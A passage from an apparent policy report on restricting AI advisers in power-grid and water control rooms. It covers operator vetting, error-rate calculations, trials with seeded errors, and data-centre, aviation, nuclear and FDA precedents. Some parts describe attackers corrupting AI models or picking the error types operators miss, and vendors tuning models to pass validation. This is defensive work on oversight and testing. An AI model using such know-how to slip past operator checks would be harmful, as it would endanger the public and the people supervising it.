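None of the four tools has a published count of wrong decisions, overloads or customers cut off with and without its advice. In a useful comparison, operators would handle the same events with their current tools, with the best conventional software and with the AI adviser, and someone other than the vendor would report the results. If the comparison left out conventional software, AI could get credit for improvements that ordinary contingency analysis would have delivered.

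Until such figures exist, we can only illustrate the effect of a delay. The table applies the combined error formula to one operator who makes 180 consequential decisions a year and has an unaided error rate of 3%, a miss rate of 50% and a false rejection rate of 10%. It shows how a year without the adviser would change the number of errors, first counting all errors equally and then counting each adviser mistake the operator accepts as five errors.

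| Adviser error rate | Effect of a year's delay, all errors equal | Effect with accepted mistakes counted as five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 fewer errors | 40 fewer |
| 5% | 0.3 more | 18 fewer |
| 2% | 3.0 more | 4.2 fewer |
| 1% | 3.9 more | 0.3 more |
| 0.5% | 4.4 more | 2.6 more |

If advisers have an error rate of 5%, a delay would lose almost no benefit, even on the count most favourable to AI. At 0.5%, it would lose some benefit on both counts. If advisers keep improving, a restriction that loses little benefit in its first year could lose a lot by its third, so a regulator would need to repeat the comparison as new versions appear.

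The adviser's mistakes may also be harder to spot as they become rarer. If operators missed 90% of them, the adviser's error rate would have to fall below about 0.6% before a delay did more harm than good on the weighted count. Even an excellent adviser would make some errors because of bad data, such as a plant's false declaration of zero output. But operators working alone would often make the same errors, so a delay would not prevent those.

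## Which narrower roles could an adviser have in the meantime?

A utility can use AI in narrower roles without having it recommend live switching. Most of the benefits reported so far come from work that leaves the operator less to check. The table lists roles in order of how much checking they require, starting with the least. The times are rough estimates, since nobody seems to have measured them.

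| Role | Benefit kept | Likely failure | What the operator has to check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and training | Remedies that engineers have studied in advance; practice for rare events | A plan that no longer fits the grid | Whether the plan's assumptions still hold | Hours for engineers, a minute or two on shift |
| Finding procedures | Less searching | An outdated or wrong passage | The original page | Under a minute |
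| Summarising alarms | Less reading | A missing alarm | Every alarm that the summary left out | As long as reading them all |
| Warning about an action the operator has chosen | A second look at the operator's own decision | Silence about a bad action, or a false warning | The reason for the warning | Under a minute |
| Ranking options that passed a simulation | A search of far more options than a person could try | Wrong inputs, or a good option missing from the list | The inputs and the trade-offs | 10 to 30 minutes |
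| Recommending one live action | The quickest help | A plausible but wrong action | The problem, the inputs, the effect and what happens after one more failure | Several minutes, often more than the operator has |

### From planning to live advice

Planning is the easiest role to supervise because engineers can recalculate a plan before anyone relies on it. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, describes a tool that the grid operator SPP is developing with Hitachi and NVIDIA to help study how new power stations would affect the grid. These studies now take 18 to 27 months, and SPP hopes to cut that by up to 80%. Applicants can still choose a conventional study, which gives engineers results to compare with the AI's.

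A planning mistake can still reach the control room later, and operators may trust it because it comes from a documented study. A switching plan written on Monday may rely on a breaker that a crew takes out of service on Wednesday. Each plan should therefore list the equipment it assumes is available, so that the operator can check it against the outage log. Training has a similar weakness. Stewart and colleagues warn that simulated data often leaves out unusual events that the researchers didn't think of, so a crew that practises only on AI-generated scenarios could be unprepared for them.

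An adviser that looks up procedures is easy to check if it links to the original page. Southern California Edison has a chatbot called Orca for the engineers who run its communications network. It uses the company's telecoms manuals and data to answer questions about equipment and faults. Stewart and colleagues still call for strict validation of such answers, because a mistake in technical guidance could have serious consequences.

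An adviser can also check an action the operator has already chosen and report only the problems it finds. The operator still has the advantage of deciding before seeing any advice. This role would have suited the staff at Landesbergen, who hadn't calculated the effect of joining the busbars.

Suppose operators choose wrongly in 3% of decisions, and the adviser warns them about 80% of those choices and about 5% of the good ones. Suppose they reconsider after every warning and then get 90% of those decisions right. In 1,000 decisions they make 30 wrong choices, of which the adviser misses 6. It issues about 72 warnings, two-thirds of them false, and operators still decide wrongly after about 7 of them. The total is about 13 errors, the same as with the adviser in earlier examples that recommends actions and is wrong 2% of the time.

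Operators might come to treat silence as approval and choose less carefully. In this example, though, the warnings would remain worthwhile unless the operators' own error rate tripled, to about 9%. False warnings would do more harm in an emergency, when reconsidering a good decision could use up the remaining time. A warning is advice on a live decision, so the proposed restriction would probably forbid this role unless a regulator made an exception.

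A ranked list of options gives the operator more to check. Stewart and colleagues describe a hybrid in which a neural network proposes a control action and a physics-based calculation verifies it. If every option on the list has passed such a calculation, the operator can concentrate on the data used in the calculation and on the trade-offs between options. But if the operator has only a few minutes to decide, the list would work much like a single recommendation.

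### The alarm that the summary leaves out

Alarm summaries are hard to place in this order because they can mislead an operator as badly as a wrong recommendation, even though they recommend nothing.

Suppose the storm in the overloaded-line case sets off 60 alarms, and the adviser shows the operator only six. It leaves out the alarm for a lost data link to the substation at the far end of the third line, because such faults are usually minor, but the lost link has frozen the readings from that substation. One of the third line's two circuits then trips, and the operator's screen still shows both in service. The operator decides, without any recommendation from the adviser, to join the busbars. The action passes a simulation because the simulation uses the same frozen readings, but the surviving line stays 13% over its limit.

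The operator could have found the missing alarm only by reading the full list, which would have taken five minutes at five seconds per alarm, and the operator had four minutes. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, warn that a constant stream of AI alerts can overload operators, and they recommend systems that show only the most relevant information. That is reasonable advice, but it means the operator doesn't see what the system filters out.

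A utility can reduce this risk without improving the AI. Its engineers can list alarms that must always appear on the screen, such as tripped breakers, exceeded limits and lost data links, even if the adviser would leave them out. If 15 of the 60 alarms are on that list, the operator can read them in 75 seconds. The summary can then put the other alarms in order, with the originals beside it. The operator saves less time this way, and the engineers may leave an important alarm off the list, but the AI can't omit any alarm that is on it.

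### A grid of consequence and time

The type of output is therefore a poor way to judge the danger. A regulator could instead ask how much harm a mistake would do and how long the operator has to find it. Three existing schemes help with this, though none combines the two questions in quite this way.

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes of oversight. In full automation, the AI acts without routine human involvement. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human in the loop, it acts only after a person approves. With a human in command, people set the goals and limits, and the AI works within them. They write mainly about robots, such as drones that inspect power lines, but apply the modes to infrastructure generally. They recommend human approval for restoring service and reconfiguring a network, where errors may cause major harm,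 and human command for crises that nobody planned for.

An adviser can't act, so it always has a human in the loop, whether it is helping to plan the next day or making a recommendation that an operator has four minutes to consider. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and too much information impair people's judgement in a crisis, which is also when AI is most likely to face situations outside its training. They conclude that neither people nor AI is sufficient alone, but they don't explain what to do when the operator has no time to check the AI's advice.

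Stewart and colleagues imagine that an attacker has corrupted an AI system's data or model, then rate the consequences from green to red by the size and length of the outage, the danger to people, damage to equipment, cost and several other criteria. They also consider whether the system is available, accurate and fast enough for its job. For example, a tool that detects a fallen line before it starts a fire can't tolerate delay, but planning can. The ratings are four researchers' judgements of how bad a failure would be and don't account for how likely it is.

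They also rate the consequences of doing without AI, which most risk assessments leave out.

| Use | Consequence if the AI is compromised | Consequence of not using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Automatic grid control | Highest | Moderate |

On these ratings, the case for early use with safeguards is strongest for fault-finding and weakest for automatic grid control. The comparison is rough because the rating with the AI system is for locating faults, while the rating without it is for detecting them.

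EASA classifies AI in aviation by how much authority the person keeps. At Level 1A, the AI gathers, organises or predicts information. At Level 1B, it helps someone choose between options. At Level 2A, it carries out decisions that the person can check and override. At Level 2B, the person has only partial authority. At Level 3A, the person can intervene only after an alert, and at Level 3B nobody is involved. Draft guidance on Level 3 would complete the scheme, and EASA (2026) opened it for comment until 12 August.

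The incomplete alarm summary belongs at Level 1A, the lowest of EASA's levels. A ranked list and a single recommendation both count as Level 1B, and the person has full authority up to Level 2A. The levels help decide who may act, but they don't measure how hard a mistake is to notice, so EASA also considers how critical the system is.

In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. It also proposes that a tool may need no formal qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified, but that it should meet a standard that matches the risk if people rely on its outputs without such verification. By that test, a next-day plan that engineers recalculate could go ahead now, while a busbar recommendation that an operator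 has four minutes to check would need much more evidence.

Combining the three schemes gives a grid like this one.

| Harm from a mistake | Under a minute | A few minutes | An hour or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Automatic action within limits; human on the loop or out of it (Levels 2B to 3B) | Single recommendations, or automatic action that the operator can reverse; human in or on the loop (1B or 2A) | Any advisory role, with spot checks; human in the loop (1A or 1B) |
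| High | No AI advice; conventional protection acts automatically | Prepared plans, procedures and warnings, plus alarm summaries beside a fixed list of critical alarms; human in the loop (1A or 1B) | Ranked options or one recommendation, after an independent check; human in the loop (1B) |

The cell for high harm and under a minute is the most disputed. Sharma and Pursiainen would allow AI to prevent cascading failures where people are physically too slow, provided that the system's design and safeguards ensure safety. In Energy Central's *AI and Critical Infrastructure*, the consultant Tom Alrich leaves millisecond decisions to relays and controllers that follow fixed rules, and allows AI only to advise. Alrich's position seems safer for now, because engineers can test a relay's few rules far more thoroughly than a neural network. Under either position, nobody could vet advice in a few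 milliseconds.

Alrich's other rules are harder to apply to a control room. One forbids the AI from deciding for the person when a time limit runs out. A utility can keep such a limit out of its software, but an overloaded line will still trip if the operator takes too long.

### The overloaded line and a chlorine tank

The overloaded line combines high potential harm with only a few minutes to act, so the adviser would not invent a switching action during the storm. It would do most of its work the day before, calculating remedies for the loss of either line into the city. Engineers would then simulate these remedies and agree on them with neighbouring companies. When the line fails, the adviser finds the matching remedy. The operator checks the remedy's assumptions against the outage log and calls the substation, then decides whether to use it. If the adviser's own simulation shows a new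 overload, the adviser warns the operator before the switch moves.

This arrangement keeps much of the benefit for failures that engineers expected, and it provides the documented study that ISO New England normally requires. But engineers can't prepare for every combination of failures. A region with 100 lines has 4,950 possible pairs of line failures, and reviewing a plan for each pair would take 825 hours at ten minutes per plan. A severe storm can take out more than two lines. In an unfamiliar situation, the operator would have the warnings but no plan, and might have to cut off customers whom a good recommendation could have kept supplied. An AI adviser is also most likely to be wrong in such situations, so it is hard to say how much the operator would lose by not having its recommendations.

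Water treatment often allows more time. Suppose a water works adds chlorine as water enters a 4,000-cubic-metre tank, and 1,000 cubic metres flow through every hour. The chlorine is at its target of 1 milligram per litre, but the sensor has drifted and shows 0.3. Relying on this reading, an AI adviser recommends adding another 2 milligrams per litre.

If the operator accepts, the true level rises to about 1.1 after 15 minutes and 1.4 after an hour, on its way to 3, assuming the tank is well mixed and ignoring chlorine that breaks down in it. The operator can test a sample by hand in a few minutes, before or shortly after changing the dose. The test doesn't depend on the faulty sensor, so it exposes the mistake however convincing the adviser's explanation sounds.

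Too much or too little chlorine could harm many people, so this case belongs in the cell for high harm and an hour or more. The adviser can give a single recommendation if the works requires a hand test before any large change. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise recommend human approval in the water sector where an intervention affects safety or continuity of service. At a works with no tank after the dosing point, a change in dose would reach customers much sooner, so the same advice would belong in a stricter cell.

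### Limits that no advice can exceed

A utility can also make bad advice less dangerous without making people better at spotting it. For example, a physical limit on the chlorine pump could stop anyone from raising the dose by more than 0.5 milligrams per litre. If the adviser recommended adding 2 and the operator accepted, the level in the tank would settle at 1.5 instead of 3. The limit works equally well against a tired operator, a faulty model and an intruder who has taken over the control software, as long as none of them can change it from the same screen.

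Stewart and colleagues recommend such engineering controls, along with a manual override and a return to conventional control when the AI's output falls outside its expected range. They also describe "watchdog" programs that monitor an AI system's input data and processing time and raise an alert when something looks wrong.

Limits stop extreme actions but don't ensure that the chosen action is right. If the sensor read too high, the adviser might recommend stopping the chlorine, so the pump would need a minimum dose as well as a maximum. Even a dose between the two could be too low if polluted water entered the works. Engineers also have to decide how tight to make the limits, since a pump that can never exceed its normal dose can't deliver enough chlorine when the water needs more.

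Fixed limits are harder to set for grid switching. A synchronism-check relay blocks a breaker from closing when the voltages on its two sides are out of step, but it doesn't prevent an overload elsewhere. Joining two busbars can be safe at noon but dangerous at six if the power flows change. A limit that accounts for this has to calculate those flows, and the calculation can fail for the same reasons as the advice.

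### From advice to control in a data centre

Google's data centres are a well-documented example of replacing vetting with limits. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to save energy on cooling, and operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling over more machines. But the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

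DeepMind then let the AI control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards actions in which it has low confidence and chooses the one that saves the most energy within safety limits set by operators. The data centre's own control system checks the instruction against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

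The other safeguards deal with failure. Software monitors the AI continuously and switches the system to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit. The handover is gradual so that the equipment doesn't change suddenly. The cloud system stays in constant contact with the site. Conventional rules take over when the AI is off, and operators can override it at any time. DeepMind also confined the AI to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, the improvement in energy efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later.

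Gamble and Gao were describing their own product and don't report how often the AI broke a limit or an operator had to step in. Their account still suggests that limits can replace much of the vetting people had done on each recommendation. The operators wanted automation because acting on the advice was laborious, not because a trial had shown that their checks were unnecessary. Operators at a utility may also want automation if an adviser gives them more recommendations than they can comfortably handle.

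Cooling is an easier problem than running a grid. Temperatures usually change slowly enough for a backup to take over, and engineers can express many of the limits as simple ranges. When the right action is unclear, the cooling system can return to a neutral state. Grid operators have no neutral state to return to when a line is overloaded, because doing nothing may also cause a blackout. A cooling mistake also mostly stays within one site, whereas a switching action on the grid changes flows across the network almost at once, including on lines that belong to other companies.

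The cooling system also has far more opportunities to learn. It makes 180 decisions in 15 hours, as many as the operator in earlier examples makes in a year, and the energy meter soon shows whether each one helped. Grid emergencies are rare and varied, but Swissgrid's automatic activation of reserve power is more like cooling.

Stewart and colleagues suggest moving from human approval to automatic action for specific functions once a pilot has met clear criteria, such as 99% of recommendations being correct. That threshold might suit cooling, where the next decision comes five minutes later. For an operator with 180 consequential decisions a year, it would allow almost two wrong actions annually, all unchecked.

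### Whose instruction prevails

Operators also need to know what to do when the adviser contradicts another source of instructions. The aviation industry learned this from a collision that involved no AI. Airliners carry TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft independently of air traffic control. If two aircraft are about to collide, it issues coordinated instructions, usually for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

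On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing freighter were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. One member of the Tupolev's crew pointed out the instruction to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. According to *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS but the Tupolev's crew did not, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, records 71 deaths.

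The crew had conflicting instructions and no clear rule for choosing between them. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that investigators found the international rules on how pilots should respond to collision-avoidance systems such as TCAS ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. Pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

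Pilots give up most of their freedom to vet and reject TCAS instructions because they have only seconds to act, and because each instruction is safe only if the other crew follows theirs. Descending would probably have saved the Tupolev if the Boeing had stayed level. TCAS also has a single narrow task, its own source of data, and fixed logic that has been extensively tested. No AI adviser for grid switching has a comparable record, so requiring operators to obey one would be premature. Alrich's rules forbid any policy that requires a person to accept an AI's recommendation, which is sensible for a grid-switching adviser but would have been wrong for TCAS.

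Control rooms can face a similar coordination problem. Suppose two neighbouring utilities each have an overloaded line, and a third line between them can carry another 200 megawatts. Each utility's adviser recommends moving 150 megawatts onto it. Both recommendations pass a simulation that assumes the neighbour does nothing, but the two transfers together would overload the third line by 100 megawatts. If one utility phones to object, the other's operator needs to know immediately whether to wait or go ahead.

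Utilities can decide in advance whose direction takes priority in a conflict. Automatic protection should come first, because it has to act before anyone can discuss what to do. The regional reliability coordinator, such as MISO, would come second. North American control rooms must already follow its instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. Plans agreed with neighbours would come third, then the operator's own judgement, and the AI adviser last. The coordinator can be wrong, as the Überlingen controller was, so if the adviser finds a danger in an instruction, the operator should tell the coordinator at once. But the coordinator would decide whether to change the instruction, since only it knows what the neighbouring control rooms are about to do.

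## What evidence would justify lifting the restriction?

Two results together would justify lifting the restriction for a particular adviser in a particular control room. The miss rate would have to be below a limit set in advance, and operators would have to make fewer or less serious errors with the adviser than without it.

A low miss rate is not enough alone, because operators could achieve it by rejecting nearly all advice. Nor is a better average, which is weak evidence about an attack or a fault that many utilities share.

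### Four stages and their pass conditions

A utility can collect this evidence in four stages, each riskier than the one before. The figures below are illustrative and assume a control room that makes two consequential decisions a day.

| Stage | What happens | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | The adviser runs on live data for a year; operators do not see its advice | No more than 8 wrong recommendations in 730 |
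| Simulator trial | Operators vet advice that includes seeded errors | Miss rate below the bound, and fewer or milder errors than without the adviser |
| Limited live use | One control room uses the advice when it has an hour or more to check it | Operators check as often as they did in the simulator, and no accepted advice breaches a safety limit |
| General use with monitoring | Operators face seeded errors in a simulator every quarter | Fewer than 6 misses in 40 |

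CISA and its partners recommend testing in a similar order, first on test equipment, then on realistic systems that are not in service, and only then on live ones, but they set no pass mark for any step.

During shadow operation, each time an operator makes a consequential decision, the software stores the adviser's recommendation and the data available then. Engineers later correct the data, simulate both the recommendation and the operator's action, and grade the two without knowing which is which. If no more than eight of 730 recommendations are wrong, the utility can be 95% confident that the adviser's error rate is below 2%. This calculation assumes the decisions are independent, so thirty decisions based on the same faulty data during one storm should count as far fewer than thirty.

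The same grading measures the unaided error rate. If operators were wrong in 22 of the 730 decisions, their true error rate would probably be between 2% and 4.5%. For an adviser that is wrong 2% of the time, and whose accepted mistakes do five times the usual harm, the break-even miss rate would then be between 18% and 40%. A cautious regulator would base the bound on the lower end of that range.

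A utility might want operators to see the advice during this stage so that they get used to it. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing control-room designs, covers a comparable arrangement, in which new displays that are not yet functional sit beside the old ones. It warns that staff may use the new displays by accident or without realising that they don't work, and calls for a clear indication of their status. Operators who have seen an adviser's advice are also no longer unaided, so their decisions can't serve as the comparison.

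### How many seeded errors the trial needs

Suppose the regulator sets the bound on the miss rate at 5%. If the true rate were 5%, operators would have about a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching 59 seeded errors in a row. Catching all 59 would therefore show, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. In general, a trial that allows no misses needs *n* seeded errors, where *n* is the smallest whole number for which (1 − *b*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 and *b* is the bound. Each miss the trial allows raises the number of seeded errors needed.

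| Bound on the miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The smallest trial is usually a poor choice. A control room with a true miss rate of 1% is well within the 5% bound, but it would fail the 59-error trial, which allows no misses, 45% of the time. It would fail 24% of the time in a trial with 93 errors and one allowed miss, and 13% of the time with 124 errors and two allowed misses.

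The organisers also have to set the number of errors beforehand. If a utility planned a trial of 59 errors but extended it to 93 after one miss, a control room exactly at the bound would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of passing. A vendor that submitted fourteen versions of its adviser, all exactly at the bound, would have an even chance of getting at least one through the 59-error trial. The regulator should therefore register every attempt and publish the failures.

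These figures assume that each seeded error is an independent test, but an operator who misses one is more likely to miss the next. If each operator sees *k* errors and the results within an operator have a correlation of ρ, the trial needs 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ times as many errors. With six errors per operator and a correlation of 0.2, the 59 errors double to 118, which would take 20 operators. To show a miss rate below 1%, the trial would need 598 errors and 100 operators, more than many utilities employ. The regulator can't estimate the correlation from a trial with no misses, so it has to assume a value in advance.

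Testing a small group on more errors doesn't solve the problem. At a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of tests on one operator is equivalent to only five independent ones (1 divided by 0.2). Eight operators could therefore never supply more than 40, and even if all 40 results were clean, the lowest bound they could meet is about 7%. This limit applies if the eight stand in for colleagues who will do the job later. If nobody else will use the adviser, the utility can test each of the eight thoroughly.

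A 5% bound on the miss rate would be very demanding, since a control room that relies on judgement alone can reasonably be assumed to miss about half of the adviser's errors. The break-even miss rate is a less arbitrary starting point. If each accepted mistake counts as five errors, the break-even rate is about 27% for an adviser that is wrong 2% of the time, and a trial of 59 independent errors could then allow nine misses. But meeting that rate only ensures that the adviser does no harm on average, and a regulator worried about attackers or shared faults would want a lower figure.

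The trial should count the wrong recommendations that get past the whole vetting process, including any automatic simulation. In the earlier example, the software stopped 80% of wrong recommendations and operators missed 90% of the rest, so the whole process missed 18%. That would meet a bound of 27% but not one of 10%. The organisers therefore have to plant errors before the automatic check, and include enough bad input data, such as stuck meters and unrecorded outages, that the check can't catch everything. Shadow operation can show which kinds of mistake the adviser makes, but it may yield only eight mistakes in a year, so engineers will have to construct most of the planted errors.

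### Comparing operators with and without the adviser

For the second result, the same operators handle comparable events with and without the adviser, using the best conventional software in both cases. Wrong advice is far more common in the trial than in service, so the raw totals would be misleading. The organisers should instead measure how often operators make the wrong decision after wrong advice and after correct advice, then weight the two rates by how often the adviser was wrong and right in shadow operation.

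Suppose operators decide wrongly in 51.5% of cases after wrong advice and in 0.3% after correct advice. If the adviser is wrong 2% of the time, operators' overall error rate is 0.02 × 51.5% + 0.98 × 0.3%, or about 1.3%. Because the trial records operators' final decisions, nobody has to assume that those who reject advice do as well as they would have alone.

Comparing small error rates takes many decisions. If wrong advice appeared at its natural frequency, a trial would need about 900 decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 1.3% from one of 3%. At ten minutes per decision, that is 300 hours of simulator time in total. A trial with harder events would need fewer decisions. If unaided operators erred on 30% of these events and aided operators on 13%, about 70 decisions in each condition would be enough. But an adviser that helps with hard events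 may not help with ordinary ones, so the trial needs both.

To judge whether errors are milder, the organisers can let the simulation continue after each wrong decision and record how many customers lose power and how long equipment exceeds its limits. An adviser that replaced ten brief overloads with one city-wide blackout would then fail, even though it reduced the number of errors.

Parts of such a trial already exist. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test grid experts who use a machine-learning assistant in a real-time simulation. It measures the experts' trust and workload and collects their comments. The trial would mainly need to add a count of the wrong recommendations they accept.

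### What limited live use adds

A year of live use at one post would produce only about 15 wrong recommendations. Even if operators caught all 15, the upper bound on their miss rate would be 27%, so this stage can't confirm the miss rate measured in the simulator trial. It can show whether operators behave as they did in that trial. If they opened the outage log before 95% of decisions in the trial but only 60% on real shifts, the trial's miss rate no longer applies. The utility would learn this within weeks, without waiting for a wrong recommendation.

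The first live uses should be decisions that operators have at least an hour to make, with a second person reviewing each one. Advice that operators must act on within four minutes would need its own simulator trial with that time limit, followed by a live period in which operators use only recommendations that match a prepared plan. This live period would be close to the narrower role such an adviser could already have, which limits the risk but also means it would provide little evidence about advice nobody has studied.

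### What the trial cannot show

If a tenth of the advice in a trial is wrong, each operator needs 60 recommendations, or about ten hours in the simulator, to see six wrong ones. At a realistic 2%, each would need 300 recommendations and 50 hours. A utility could instead test some operators with half of the advice wrong and others with a tenth wrong, and measure how much the miss rate rises when errors are rarer. In visual-search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate roughly doubled again as targets became rarer, from one in ten to one in a hundred, so a regulator could require the trial's miss rate to be no more than half the permitted limit. Because operators in a trial expect errors, the utility could later plant occasional errors in next-day plans, where engineers would remove them before anyone moved a switch.

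New kinds of emergency are harder to cover, since people can only write scenarios they have thought of. A separate team should write the scenarios, keep them secret from the vendor and the operators, and combine failures that usually occur apart, such as a frozen alarm system and an outdated network model. Approval can also be limited to conditions the trial included. If no scenario had more than three lines out of service, the software would stop giving advice when a fourth tripped. Operators would then lose the adviser in the worst storms, when they might want it most, but nobody would have evidence that it helped in those conditions.

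A low average miss rate offers little protection against an attacker, because the attacker can choose the type of error that people miss most often. Suppose operators miss half of the errors caused by false maintenance notes and none of the others. If errors of this type make up a tenth of those seeded in the trial, the overall miss rate is only 5%, but an attacker who knew about the weakness would succeed half the time. The trial should therefore report the miss rate for each type of error separately. Showing that every rate is below 5% would take at least 59 errors of each type. CISA and its partners also recommend regular red-teaming, in which specialists attack the system to find weaknesses that can then be fixed, though a failed attack is poor evidence that none exist.

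A trial of a few days can't show how operators will vet advice after a year of mostly good recommendations. The utility can repeat a smaller test every quarter and include some decisions without the adviser, to see whether operators' unaided skill is falling too. Suppose 20 operators each face two planted errors a quarter, and six or more misses in total count as a failure. A control room with a true miss rate of 5% would fail by chance about once in 70 quarters, while one whose rate had risen to 20% would fail 84% of the time. A smaller decline, from 5% to 10%, could go unnoticed for a year or more.

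### Nuclear control rooms

NUREG-0711 describes the closest precedent, integrated system validation, which tests whole crews in a simulator. Much of what the NRC looks for there would suit a trial of an AI adviser. The applicant has to name the pass/fail measures for each scenario beforehand, and the NRC won't accept a submission that only promises to work out the details later. Participants should be people who will use the equipment. Applicants should not pick strong crews, reuse people from earlier evaluations or coach anyone on the chosen scenarios, though participants should train until their performance is stable.

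The guide also allows a pass mark to be based on an existing system that everyone considers acceptable. Requiring operators to do at least as well with the adviser as without it applies the same idea. The guide tells applicants to leave a margin, because real performance may vary more than test performance, and to state the test's limitations, such as the absence of conflict between safety and production in a simulator.

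The guide's sections on choosing participants and designing the test don't specify a minimum number of crews. It even advises against assigning scenarios to crews at random, because randomisation only controls bias when there are many crews. To use the guide for an AI adviser, the regulator would have to add sample sizes.

This approach is gaining legal support. In 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a licensing rule for advanced reactors that explicitly requires human factors engineering, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*.

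### Human Readiness Levels

Mussi and colleagues point to Human Readiness Levels as a framework for designing AI that works well with people. The nine-level scale is modeled on NASA's Technology Readiness Levels, which rate how mature equipment is. At level 6, the developers have demonstrated the design with people in a realistic simulation. By level 8, representative users have tested the finished system in real operations. At level 9, the system is in regular use and someone systematically monitors how people perform with it.

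The last three stages of the proposed sequence fit those levels fairly well. Shadow operation has no equivalent level because it involves no user. A regulator could use the scale to express an adviser's progress as a single number and to identify products whose technology is ready but whose users have never been tested. However, the scale doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so two assessors could disagree about whether a control room with a 30% miss rate had reached level 6.

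### Medical software that a doctor can check

One US rule on advisory software depends directly on whether users can vet its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software is intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that fails any of the criteria is still legal but remains subject to oversight as a device.

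Under the current guidance from the FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice (*Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). For example, a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems can be exempt from oversight, but not if it predicts them for the next 24 hours. By that reasoning, a switching plan for tomorrow could be exempt, but the four-minute busbar recommendation could not.

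Another of the FDA's criteria would cover many grid advisers, however much time operators had to vet the advice. Under this criterion, software that analyses a continuous signal remains a device. The FDA treats a single blood glucose test as ordinary medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor as a signal. An adviser that reads live meters resembles software that analyses such a stream.

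The FDA guidance describes what a reviewer needs, including the inputs, how the developer validated the algorithm, and a notice when data are missing or corrupted. A control room could use the same list. But the FDA's test is whether the software is intended to make review possible. The agency says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases, and it does not ask for the share of errors that doctors catch. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance also does not define "time-critical." A rule for infrastructure could define it in minutes.

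### Who sets the bound and runs the trial

The regulator should set the bound, because the public bears most of the harm from a blackout or contaminated water, while the vendor and the utility receive much of the benefit. It should publish its assumptions about severity and the unaided error rate, so that others can challenge them. The bound will differ between sectors and between advice that gives operators four minutes to respond and advice that gives them an hour.

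Neither the vendor nor the utility's project team should run the trial. NUREG-0711 requires a validation team whose members have never worked on the design, but allows them to work for the same organisation as the designers. That seems too lenient for a product whose sales depend on the result. A laboratory or university with a suitable simulator could run the trial and hold the secret scenarios, paid for by a fee that the regulator collects from vendors.

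A small water company can't afford a trial with 118 seeded errors, and a result from a large utility may not apply to its staff. One compromise is to run a full trial in several typical control rooms, then a short test at each company. If four operators were each given five seeded errors, and the company passed if they missed three or fewer in total, a control room with a true miss rate of 5% would pass about 98% of the time and one with a rate of 30% about 11% of the time. These figures ignore the correlation between misses by the same operator, so the real test would be somewhat worse at telling the two control rooms apart.

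### Which updates void the result

NUREG-0711 calls for a new validation when a modification may change people's tasks or how demanding those tasks are, or may interact with existing displays and procedures in ways that worsen performance. Minor changes may not need one. An AI adviser requires a further condition, because a new model can make different mistakes without changing the screen or the task.

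| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new line, limit or outage in the network data | Only the utility's usual data checks |
| A security fix that leaves the model alone | A replay of archived decisions |
| New wording or layout for the advice | A short simulator test, since presentation affects how readily people accept advice |
| A retrained or replaced model | The replay and a month of shadow operation, plus the simulator trial if the mistakes are of a new kind |
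| A new type of advice, or less time to check it | The whole sequence |

The utility can test a new version of the model by having it make recommendations for the 730 decisions stored during shadow operation, which takes hours instead of a year. Engineers then need to grade only the recommendations that have changed. The utility should withhold some of the archive from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the model to pass. If the vendor hosts the model, the contract must also bar it from replacing the model without notice.

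CISA and its partners advise owners to keep refining their models with new data, but a vendor that retrained every month would keep triggering new tests, and one that never retrained, to avoid testing, would leave known faults in place. Yearly model updates, with security fixes in between, would be a tolerable compromise. Nuclear regulation offers some help with sorting changes by importance. In June the NRC (2026) issued a guide endorsing, with clarifications, an industry method for evaluating plant changes by risk.

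### Reimposing the restriction and letting it lapse

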